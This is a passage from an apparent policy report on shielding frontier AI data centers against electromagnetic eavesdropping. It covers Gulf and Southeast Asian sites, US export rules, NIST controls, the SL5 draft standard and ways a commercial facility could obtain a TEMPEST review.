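| Electronic jammers | They may add noise while switched on | Strong transmitters need separation from the computers and their cables |
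| Backup generators | Power can come from inside the fence | Fuel crews and mechanics need regular access |
| Backup cooling | The hall can keep running without an outside water supply | More pipes leave the hall |

A successful attack would also make the TEMPEST review's findings unreliable. An explosion can bend a door or crack a shielded wall, and repair crews may arrive before anyone can vet them. Even if the servers still worked, the company would need to retest the building before loading frontier model weights again.

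### What the security agreements cover

The published US terms are mainly about keeping American chips away from China, and none appears to mention compromising emanations. Individual export licenses are not public, so one could contain an emanation requirement.

Under the May 2025 agreement, the UAE promised strict measures to prevent the diversion of chips to unauthorized users. It reserved the computing power for large US cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments agreed to improve identity checks on customers. Reuters reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China. These rules could reduce the number of hostile customers on the campus, which would also help protect against emanations attacks. But identity checks on people who rent GPUs over the internet don't cover people who could intercept emanations from nearby, such as someone in a neighboring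 shop or a contractor with a van.

The Commerce Department attached security and reporting conditions to its November 2025 authorization for G42 and Humain. A year later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed the export rules again in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center that provides significant computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

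Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of a US performance measure. That is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The threshold makes sense for preventing Chinese companies from training large models, but it doesn't protect against eavesdropping, because a spy needs only one rack near the target, even one with old servers.

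The rule also counts the combined computing power of data centers that share work over a network. The UAE therefore couldn't avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work across its new sites. A future TEMPEST condition should instead apply to each building separately, because a wide buffer at one site doesn't protect another.

The same rule formally removes the January 2025 control on exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced. A US company copying weights to Abu Dhabi no longer faces a license requirement specific to weights. The chips still need licenses, because the rule restores that requirement for certain country groups, including the one that contains the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The government could use those licenses to require a boundary test or a right to search nearby land. It could also require the operator to report new neighbors, much as it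 already requires checks on customers.

On November 15, 2026, the UAE and Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration, a US-led statement on protecting AI supply chains and critical infrastructure. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the declaration proposes five working groups, including one on "security hubs" and another on resilience. Either group could take up emanations, but nothing in the public description suggests that they will. Al-Monitor doesn't name Saudi Arabia among the signatories.

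### The case for and against building in the Gulf

The main attraction of the Gulf states for AI data centers is power. The region has "abundant, low-cost energy," according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, while US developers face slow permits and crowded grids. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, 2026) adds that the American public is turning against new data centers. In one survey, opposition to local projects rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. The United States also imported 71 percent of its large power transformers in 2023, and new restrictions on foreign grid equipment could worsen the transformer shortage.

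The Gulf's advantage has limits. The full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). According to Brookings, the United States connects new users to power faster than most countries, despite the delays. The war has also weakened the Gulf's claim to be a safe and quick place to build, and hardening may reduce its cost advantage.

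The Trump administration also wants other countries to build on American technology, and fears that they will otherwise turn to China. The UAE wants to become a center for AI as it moves its economy away from oil. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends continuing to work with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on secure data centers, with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the US in computing power.

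Brookings lists jurisdiction and dependency among its main concerns. A host government may have legal powers to demand data or change how a facility operates, and the high cost of moving a data center gives the host leverage in any dispute. The UAE's position is especially strong because it can be landlord, customer and investor at once. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment institutions and energy companies. Funds in the region are reportedly discussing taking part in OpenAI's next financing round, worth $20 billion to $30 billion.

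Saudi Arabia wants control over every layer of its AI technology, according to the Washington Institute, and it continues to work with Chinese companies. In *The Landlord Question*, Marks describes Saudi interest in a computing exchange that would give the kingdom some of the influence over prices that oil producers have through OPEC. Saudi intelligence has targeted an American technology company before. In 2022, a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of the kingdom.

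These objections are more serious than the threat from emanations. A host government that can order an operator to open the server room doesn't need to intercept emanations. Missiles can also do more damage than an eavesdropper, and do it much faster. In the Gulf, TEMPEST protection is worth paying for mainly against third countries, and against a host that wants to spy without giving an order that the company could refuse or make public. The most useful measures, such as a shielded room for keys and consoles, would cost very little compared with the $30 billion first phase.

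### Serving a model there or training one

Companies have a good commercial reason to serve models from the Gulf, because nearby users get faster answers. Training does not need to be close to users. Brookings therefore treats where to serve models and where to train them as separate decisions, and it counts the computing that researchers use to develop new models as sensitive too.

A campus that only serves finished models still holds their complete weights, so theft of one copy would be a serious loss. But the company can choose which models to send. It could keep unreleased models in the United States and send smaller versions, or wait to send a model until its successor is nearly ready. It could also give each site its own encryption keys, so that a key stolen from one site would not decrypt the copies at other sites.

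Training a model at a site exposes more than running a finished one there, because the site would hold checkpoints, training data and the code that shows how the developer improves its models. A thief who obtained these might be able to copy the current model and also build the next one. Training also needs more engineers with deep access, and their screens and passwords are easier targets than the GPUs.

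The risks of serving a model and training one are closer if only emanations are considered. Serving a model uses the same weights repeatedly, which gives an eavesdropper more repetitions of the signal to average. A synchronized training run mainly reveals its schedule and perhaps its size, which are less valuable than the weights.

Dispersal makes training harder too. Separate sites can serve users independently, but sites that train one model together must keep exchanging large updates. If a link fails or an attack closes one site, the rest may have to wait or restart from a checkpoint. The redesigned network is therefore better suited to serving models than to training them. A company could make this division a security rule by running only released models in the Gulf and keeping training and unreleased models at home.

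### Malaysia and Singapore

In Southeast Asia, by contrast, the main difficulty is the other tenants, because American companies often rent space in shared buildings. Shah and Feldman warn in Lawfare that a company that chooses a data center in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur on price alone could lose far more in stolen intellectual property than it saves. They urge companies that handle frontier AI to find out who else is in the building.

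The November 2026 export rule lists Malaysia and Singapore among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. This listing concerns chip smuggling and does not directly measure either country's ability to intercept emanations. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips there unless the receiving company, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

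That exemption leaves the US government with less control over an American company's site in Kuala Lumpur than over one in Abu Dhabi. The government can attach a condition to each chip license for the Gulf, but the company may never need a license for Malaysia, even though its racks there could be a few meters from a Chinese tenant's instead of a kilometer or more inside a fence. The Commerce Department could expand the reports it already requires to include questions about emanations, such as who the nearest other tenant is and how far away it is.

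## Who could review a commercial facility that holds unclassified weights

The US government can use chip licenses to demand a TEMPEST review at some campuses abroad, but no public rule appears to entitle a private company to one. A company that wants its own data center reviewed has to find someone qualified, and the officially qualified people work for the government and spend their time on government and contractor facilities.

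### Where national policy stops

National TEMPEST policy protects national security information, and a CTTA has to be a government employee. Weights that a company trained with its own money are normally unclassified and belong to the company. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) covers classified information that contractors receive from the government or develop themselves, but not a company's other property, however valuable.

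Suppose an AI company has two identical halls on one campus outside the continental United States. One processes Secret documents for a defense agency, and the other trains the company's next frontier model. The agency would have to consider whether the first hall needs TEMPEST protection. Nobody in government would have to review the second, even if a foreign intelligence service wanted the model much more than the documents.

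The policy does cover some unclassified information. In its 2001 manual, the U.S. Air Force uses "classified information" to include certain kinds of unclassified information, which it lists only in the secret companion volume. The 1993 instruction required reviews of unclassified processing in high-threat countries, and the Energy Department requires some contractors that hold only sensitive unclassified information to assess TEMPEST risks. But all these rules concern work done by or for the government, so they are useful precedents for reviewing a commercial facility that holds unclassified weights but don't authorize anyone to review one.

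### A control that no baseline includes

Civilian agencies and many companies choose security measures from SP 800-53, a catalog by the standards agency NIST. One of its controls, PE-19, calls for protecting a system from leaks through electromagnetic emanations. According to Open Security Architecture's *PE-19 Information Leakage*, the choice of protection depends on the system's security category or classification, the organization's policies and its tolerance for risk. PE-19 can therefore apply to unclassified systems. An optional addition, PE-19(1), requires organizations to follow national emission security policy.

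Most organizations start from a baseline instead of working through the whole catalog. A baseline is a ready-made set of controls, and there is one each for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. NIST leaves PE-19 and PE-19(1) out of all three, along with RA-6, a survey for planted surveillance devices, and PE-23, which deals with where to put a facility.

An organization has to record its reason for removing a control from its baseline, but not for omitting a control that was never in it. A data center could therefore meet every requirement of the high-impact baseline without anyone asking how far its signals travel.

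NIST says its baselines do not address classified information or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who keep trying for months or years). It advises organizations dealing with either one to consider adding controls from the catalog. This advice applies to an AI developer that expects foreign intelligence services to target it, so the developer should at least consider PE-19 and record its decision.

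Even the baselines for national security systems, set by the committee behind current TEMPEST policy, don't select PE-19 or PE-19(1) at any level (CNSS, 2022). They add PE-23, but only to protect availability, not confidentiality.

The omission matters less for government systems because TEMPEST policy applies to them separately. For example, the Defense Department checklist on STIG Viewer cites PE-19(1) together with CNSSP 300 and CNSSI 7000. An AI company that copied the national security baseline would have the same omission but no separate policy to make up for it.

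### Emanation clauses in defense contracts

A defense contract can impose emanation requirements on a private company. *Contract clauses*, a section of the Defense Department's purchasing rules (DFARS), requires contracting officers to include a standard clause when a contract involves information technology that needs protection against compromising emanations. The rule doesn't mention classification.

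The DFARS clause *Protection Against Compromising Emanations* (2019) requires the contractor to provide or use only equipment accredited to TEMPEST/1-92 or another standard named in the contract. The government can run its own tests at the contractor's facility, even on equipment with a valid accreditation. If equipment proves deficient within a year of installation, the contractor must normally correct or replace it at no cost to the government.

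A company can't invoke the clause for itself. Under DFARS, the government office that needs the work must specify the protection, the inspection requirements and the date through which an accreditation counts as current.

The clause would also suit a GPU hall poorly because it regulates equipment and doesn't require a site review. Taken literally, it would require an accreditation for every GPU used on the contract, even in the middle of a campus several kilometers wide. A contracting officer could perhaps avoid this by naming a standard that accounts for controlled distance. The Department of Defense (2019) last had a chance to modernize the clause when it updated the reference to "the current TEMPEST standard," but the standard it cited was already 27 years old.

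### What the SL5 draft requires

The most detailed attempt to apply TEMPEST rules to commercial weights is version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They lead a nonprofit task force whose technical group includes government specialists, colocation providers and security engineers from frontier AI developers.

The draft requires any system with network access to protected models or secrets to be inside a "Red Zone." A Red Zone must have continuous walls, floor and ceiling, radio-frequency shielding, and no wireless devices. It must also have its own power conditioning, meant to stop an eavesdropper from learning anything from the power line. Systems that process the protected weights must be in a further isolated area, a "Weight Enclave," in shielded racks that meet an NSA specification.

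These rules apply to every Red Zone, including remote offices. Thiergart and colleagues mention San Francisco as a possible location for a remote office. Shielding is easier to justify in such an office than at the center of a large campus, because strangers may rent the next floor and its screens are easier targets than GPUs.

The draft adapts the government's rules for SCIFs by replacing classified information with protected models and secrets, and security clearances with the company's own vetting. The chief security officer or a site security manager approves the facility. The draft's list of replacements doesn't include anyone to do the CTTA's job, although the SCIF rules rely on a CTTA to work out which TEMPEST measures a site needs.

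Thiergart and colleagues are candid about what they have not settled. Their open questions include:

- which TEMPEST zone classification a Red Zone should have
- whether shielded racks need the full NSA specification or a reduced one
- whether to isolate weights by rack, room or building
- how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share
- whether approval by a company's own staff provides meaningful assurance.

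The question about racks is difficult to answer with a single rule because the extra attenuation a rack needs depends on the controlled distance around it. An untested rack next to another tenant's cage needs about 40 dB, far less than the roughly 100 dB that an enclosure built to the NSA specification can provide. A rack with 150 meters of controlled distance needs none.

These figures assume that a GPU rack leaks no more than the Zone C limit, which nobody has shown. Still, the attenuation a rack needs depends on its surroundings, and a countermeasure review is the established way to assess those surroundings.

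A more obvious weakness of self-certification is that the chief security officer works for the company, which would lose money if rejecting a finished hall left billions of dollars' worth of GPUs idle. The Navy avoids this problem by using CTTAs who are independent of the project. A company could at least have an outside reviewer send any disagreement to its board in writing, much as the Director of National Intelligence must do for embassies.

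### An equipment test for a building

The draft tells companies to apply countermeasures to Red Zones "per NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92." But TEMPEST/1-92 is the laboratory test standard behind the Air Force's equipment zones, and it limits what a device may emit. The right documents for deciding how much shielding a wall needs or where to put a power filter are CNSSI 7000, on reviewing facilities, and TEMPEST/2-95, on installation.

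The draft's references suggest how this happened. For its TEMPEST requirements, the draft cites both the test standard and the DFARS clause. The clause correctly applies the standard to equipment, but the draft applies it to a building.

In a workable version of the requirement, engineers would measure what the racks emit, subtract the attenuation of the walls, and check whether the result outside the Red Zone is below the limit for the most protected class of equipment. But the limits are classified, so a company without cleared staff couldn't make the comparison.

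A more useful test for such a company would be to check whether signals at the boundary match its own logs, because it could do this without secret documents.

The draft also builds on PE-19(1) instead of PE-19. PE-19(1) refers companies to national policy. That policy bases protection on the information's security category or classification, and it relies on CTTAs to decide how it applies. PE-19 would suit unclassified weights better because it lets an organization choose protection according to its own policies and risk tolerance.

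### Other attempts at a standard

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models and has a single owner and tenant. The standards included NIST's catalog, the international standard ISO 27001, and SOC 2, a common audit framework for service providers. The analysis leaves out colocation buildings, where neighboring tenants are closest.

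The foundation proposes an overlay, a set of additions and changes to an existing baseline, and recommends starting from NIST's high-impact controls. Those controls don't include PE-19, which covers emanations, so adapting them to GPUs would leave emanations out again unless someone also added PE-19. The foundation identifies emanations as a gap, but the near-term recommendations in its summary deal with checkpoints, management networks, incident response and similar matters.

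NIST's draft on AI data centers, SP 800-239, contains even less on the subject. It mentions side channels as a danger in virtual environments, between tenants that share hardware, and in the small controllers administrators use to manage servers remotely. It doesn't discuss a receiver outside the building or propose any controls on emanations.

NIST is leaving the building and the site perimeter to a separate effort. A TEMPEST review has to consider both how far the equipment's signals carry and how much the building weakens them. If one team writes rules for the computers and another for the building, each may reasonably assume that the other will cover emanations, and neither set of rules could end up covering them.

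SP 800-239 would be voluntary for private companies but could still have a large effect. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that earlier NIST publications became requirements for federal contractors. Guo and Tomlinson hope that continuous compliance checks will build trust among "users, operators, and exporters," which suggests they expect the guidance to matter for chip exports. Public comments closed on September 25, 2026, but NIST could still add emanations to the final version or cover them in the companion work on buildings.

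### Uniform protection or a review of each site

The strongest argument for uniform protection is that some of it is hard to add later. Thiergart and colleagues chose the requirements in their draft because those measures take years to plan, and they warn that companies can't retrofit them on short notice. IAPS, which consulted 21 security experts, likewise found that building security in from the start is simpler, cheaper, and sometimes necessary.

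Companies also lack the threat data that a government reviewer would use. They would not need it under a uniform rule based on the assumption that every site faces a capable eavesdropper.

The main argument against requiring shielding for every Red Zone comes from the history of US policy. In the 1980s, some officers in the military services required protection without evaluating the site. A rule that covers every Red Zone would repeat part of that mistake, because it would treat a hall 2 kilometers from the nearest fence the same as a hall beside a public road.

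The comparison with the 1980s isn't exact, however. TEMPEST officers had reasons to require too much, because they were spending someone else's money and risked blame if they left something unprotected. An AI company spends its own money and wants its GPUs running quickly. IAPS expects private firms to underinvest in security because some of the harm from a breach would fall on national security and other companies. A case-by-case system run by the companies would therefore probably protect too little. The SL5 draft also covers only models above a capability threshold, so it would affect far fewer sites than the military's rules did.

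The timing of a review can matter more than the choice between the two systems. Suppose a company is building ten halls, three of which need shielding. In this example, shielding a hall costs $50 million during construction or $200 million afterward, and a review costs $1 million per hall.

| Approach | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Shield every hall during construction | $500 million |
| Review before construction, with no mistakes | $160 million |
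| Review before construction, but miss one of the three halls and shield it later | $310 million |
| Review after construction | $610 million |

An early review is much cheaper than uniform shielding, even if the reviewer makes a serious mistake. A late review is the most expensive option, which supports the task force's concern about retrofitting.

The table leaves out any losses from eavesdropping on the missed hall before it is shielded. The early review with one mistake saves $190 million compared with shielding everything. If losing a model would cost $10 billion, a 1.9 percent chance of losing it from the missed hall would cancel that saving. A risk that high is more plausible for an encryption key in a hall next to another tenant than for weights on a well-spaced campus.

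### Reviewing the slowest features first

The SL5 task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. To meet that goal, companies need to have anything that would take more than six months to add ready when the building opens, but the rest can wait for a later review.

| Part of the site | Settle before construction | Leave for a later review |
|---|---|---|
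| Land | Distance from the halls to the boundary | Changes in who occupies nearby buildings |
| Building shell | Space for shielding, and door frames that can take conductive seals | Whether to install the shielding |
| Power and cooling | Where lines and pipes enter, with room for filters and breaks | Which filters to fit, after testing |
| Racks | Floor strength and cooling for enclosures | How much attenuation the enclosures need |
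| Keys and consoles | A shielded interior room | New tests when the equipment changes |

A uniform rule makes sense only for the last row, because the room is cheap and almost any site that holds frontier weights would benefit from such a room. For the halls, the company would pay at the start for the ability to add shielding later, and would buy the shielding only if a review found a need.

An early review resolves the objection about retrofitting, but only partly resolves the one about threat data. A private engineer can do much of the technical work without classified information, including measuring controlled distance, tracing the pipes, testing the walls and recording signals at the fence. Without threat data, the reviewer could then assume that a skilled eavesdropper is in any place the company can't search. This would lead to some unnecessary protection, but less than shielding every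 hall regardless of distance.

The engineer can't determine whether a particular neighbor works for a foreign intelligence service, or what the best services can recover from a signal that a commercial laboratory considers harmless. The company needs the government's help to answer these questions.

Purpose-built sites would be good places to try an early review. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models and use one-way data links. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but now believes companies could build this narrower facility with proven technology. It would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A national security customer would also have an obvious reason to send its own CTTA.

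### Six ways to get a review

A company or a government could arrange reviews of commercial sites in at least six ways:

| Route | Legal basis | Access to secret threat data | Cost to the company | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government help | Agency's power to advise, with the company's consent | Good for the reviewer, limited for the company | Low | Good, but the company can ignore the advice |
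| Government contract | Contract terms, including the DFARS clause | Good for the reviewer, and for cleared company staff if the contract allows | Medium, and the price may cover some of it | Good if a CTTA does the review |
| Export license | Export control law | Good for the reviewer | Medium, plus delay | Good |
| Classified weights | Executive order, if the government owns or controls the weights | Good | Very high | Good |
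| New law | An act of Congress | Whatever Congress provides | Depends on the law | Potentially the best |
| Accredited private reviewers | A private agreement | None without government help | Low to medium | Depends on who chooses and pays them |

#### Voluntary help

A review by a CTTA is probably the quickest route, because it needs no new rule. The CTTA could review a company's plans, visit the site and recommend changes without revealing the country's rating. The company's cleared staff might learn more. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) refers to a classified critical infrastructure protection program, which is a possible channel for sharing secrets with private operators. IAPS recommends that the government give AI companies declassified threat intelligence in return for better reporting of security incidents. Declassified reports would be easier to use than secret ones, because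 the company could show them to its architects.

A reviewer would be hard to find. CTTAs seem to be scarce, and their agencies have classified facilities to protect. A company might also hesitate to invite a government inspector if a bad report could later appear in a lawsuit, or it might drop the review after receiving unwelcome advice.

#### Contract terms

A government customer can insist on a review and refuse to use the site until the company fixes any problems, but its authority normally extends only to the work it is buying. The company's commercial frontier model also benefits if it runs in the same hall as that work, but the review may never cover the frontier weights if the company puts the government's work in a separate building.

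If customers copied the standard clause into every AI contract, they could also return to the TEMPEST spending habits of the 1980s. An agency should ask for a countermeasure review first and require accredited equipment only where the review supports it.

#### Export-license conditions

Export licenses are the best tool for the Gulf campuses, because the US government already decides whether the chips can go there. It could require a review before each large delivery, while the company and the host country still want its approval. The review could stay secret, and the license could list only the required changes.

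This route doesn't cover campuses in the United States. It also misses some sites abroad, such as American companies' racks in Malaysian colocation buildings when the chips qualify for an exemption. Licensing officials would need help from CTTAs, since their expertise is mainly in who receives the chips and what they are used for.

#### Classifying some weights

Under the 2009 executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Weights that a company trains privately would usually not qualify. The government could buy a version of a model, commission one, or take control of one under an agreement, and then apply the whole TEMPEST system to that version.

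Classifying the weights would have severe side effects. Everyone with access to them would normally need a clearance, which would exclude most foreign engineers. The company would need government approval of its ownership and facilities, which foreign investors could complicate. Contractors generally can't store classified information abroad except in places under US government control, so the company could not keep the weights at an ordinary data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Classification might suit a model built for an intelligence agency, but for a commercial product these restrictions would be a heavy burden to accept just to get a TEMPEST review.

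#### A new law

Congress could require a review of any facility that holds the weights of models above a set capability level, and give an agency the money and staff to do it. Such a law would cover domestic campuses and colocation tenants, which contract and license terms can miss. It could also give inspectors access to company records and protect their findings from disclosure.

Wiley Rein reports that members of Congress have proposed restricting and overseeing data centers, but doesn't mention a bill that would require a TEMPEST review. The new GAO investigation that Wyden and Brown requested could help Congress decide whether such a bill is justified. Without better evidence of the threat, a law that authorized reviews at a company's request would be easier to defend than one that required shielding.

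#### Accredited private reviewers

Private firms could supply most of the labor. The Council of the European Union already accredits companies for TEMPEST work, and the US Defense Department uses accredited private assessors to check many contractors' protection of sensitive unclassified information. Even if a team of three needed three days per GPU hall, testing ten halls would take only 90 person-days and cost $270,000 at an assumed rate of $3,000 per person-day.

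A review firm that wants repeat business has a reason to please the company that hires it, and one that also sells shielding has a reason to find problems. To limit these conflicts of interest, the accrediting body could assign reviewers instead of letting companies choose them, and could bar reviewers from selling countermeasures at sites they review. IAPS hopes that a standard would let companies demonstrate their security to investors, insurers and customers, who would find a report from an assigned reviewer much more convincing than a certificate from the company's own security chief.

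Private reviewers would still lack classified threat data, so the most practical arrangement pairs them with voluntary government help. The U.S. Air Force already divides the work similarly between base staff and the CTTA. At an AI campus, an accredited firm could draft the review and send the file to a CTTA, who would check it against classified information and reply with any changes. This would take far less of the CTTA's time than a full review, but an agency would first have to agree to accept files from companies that have no classified contract.
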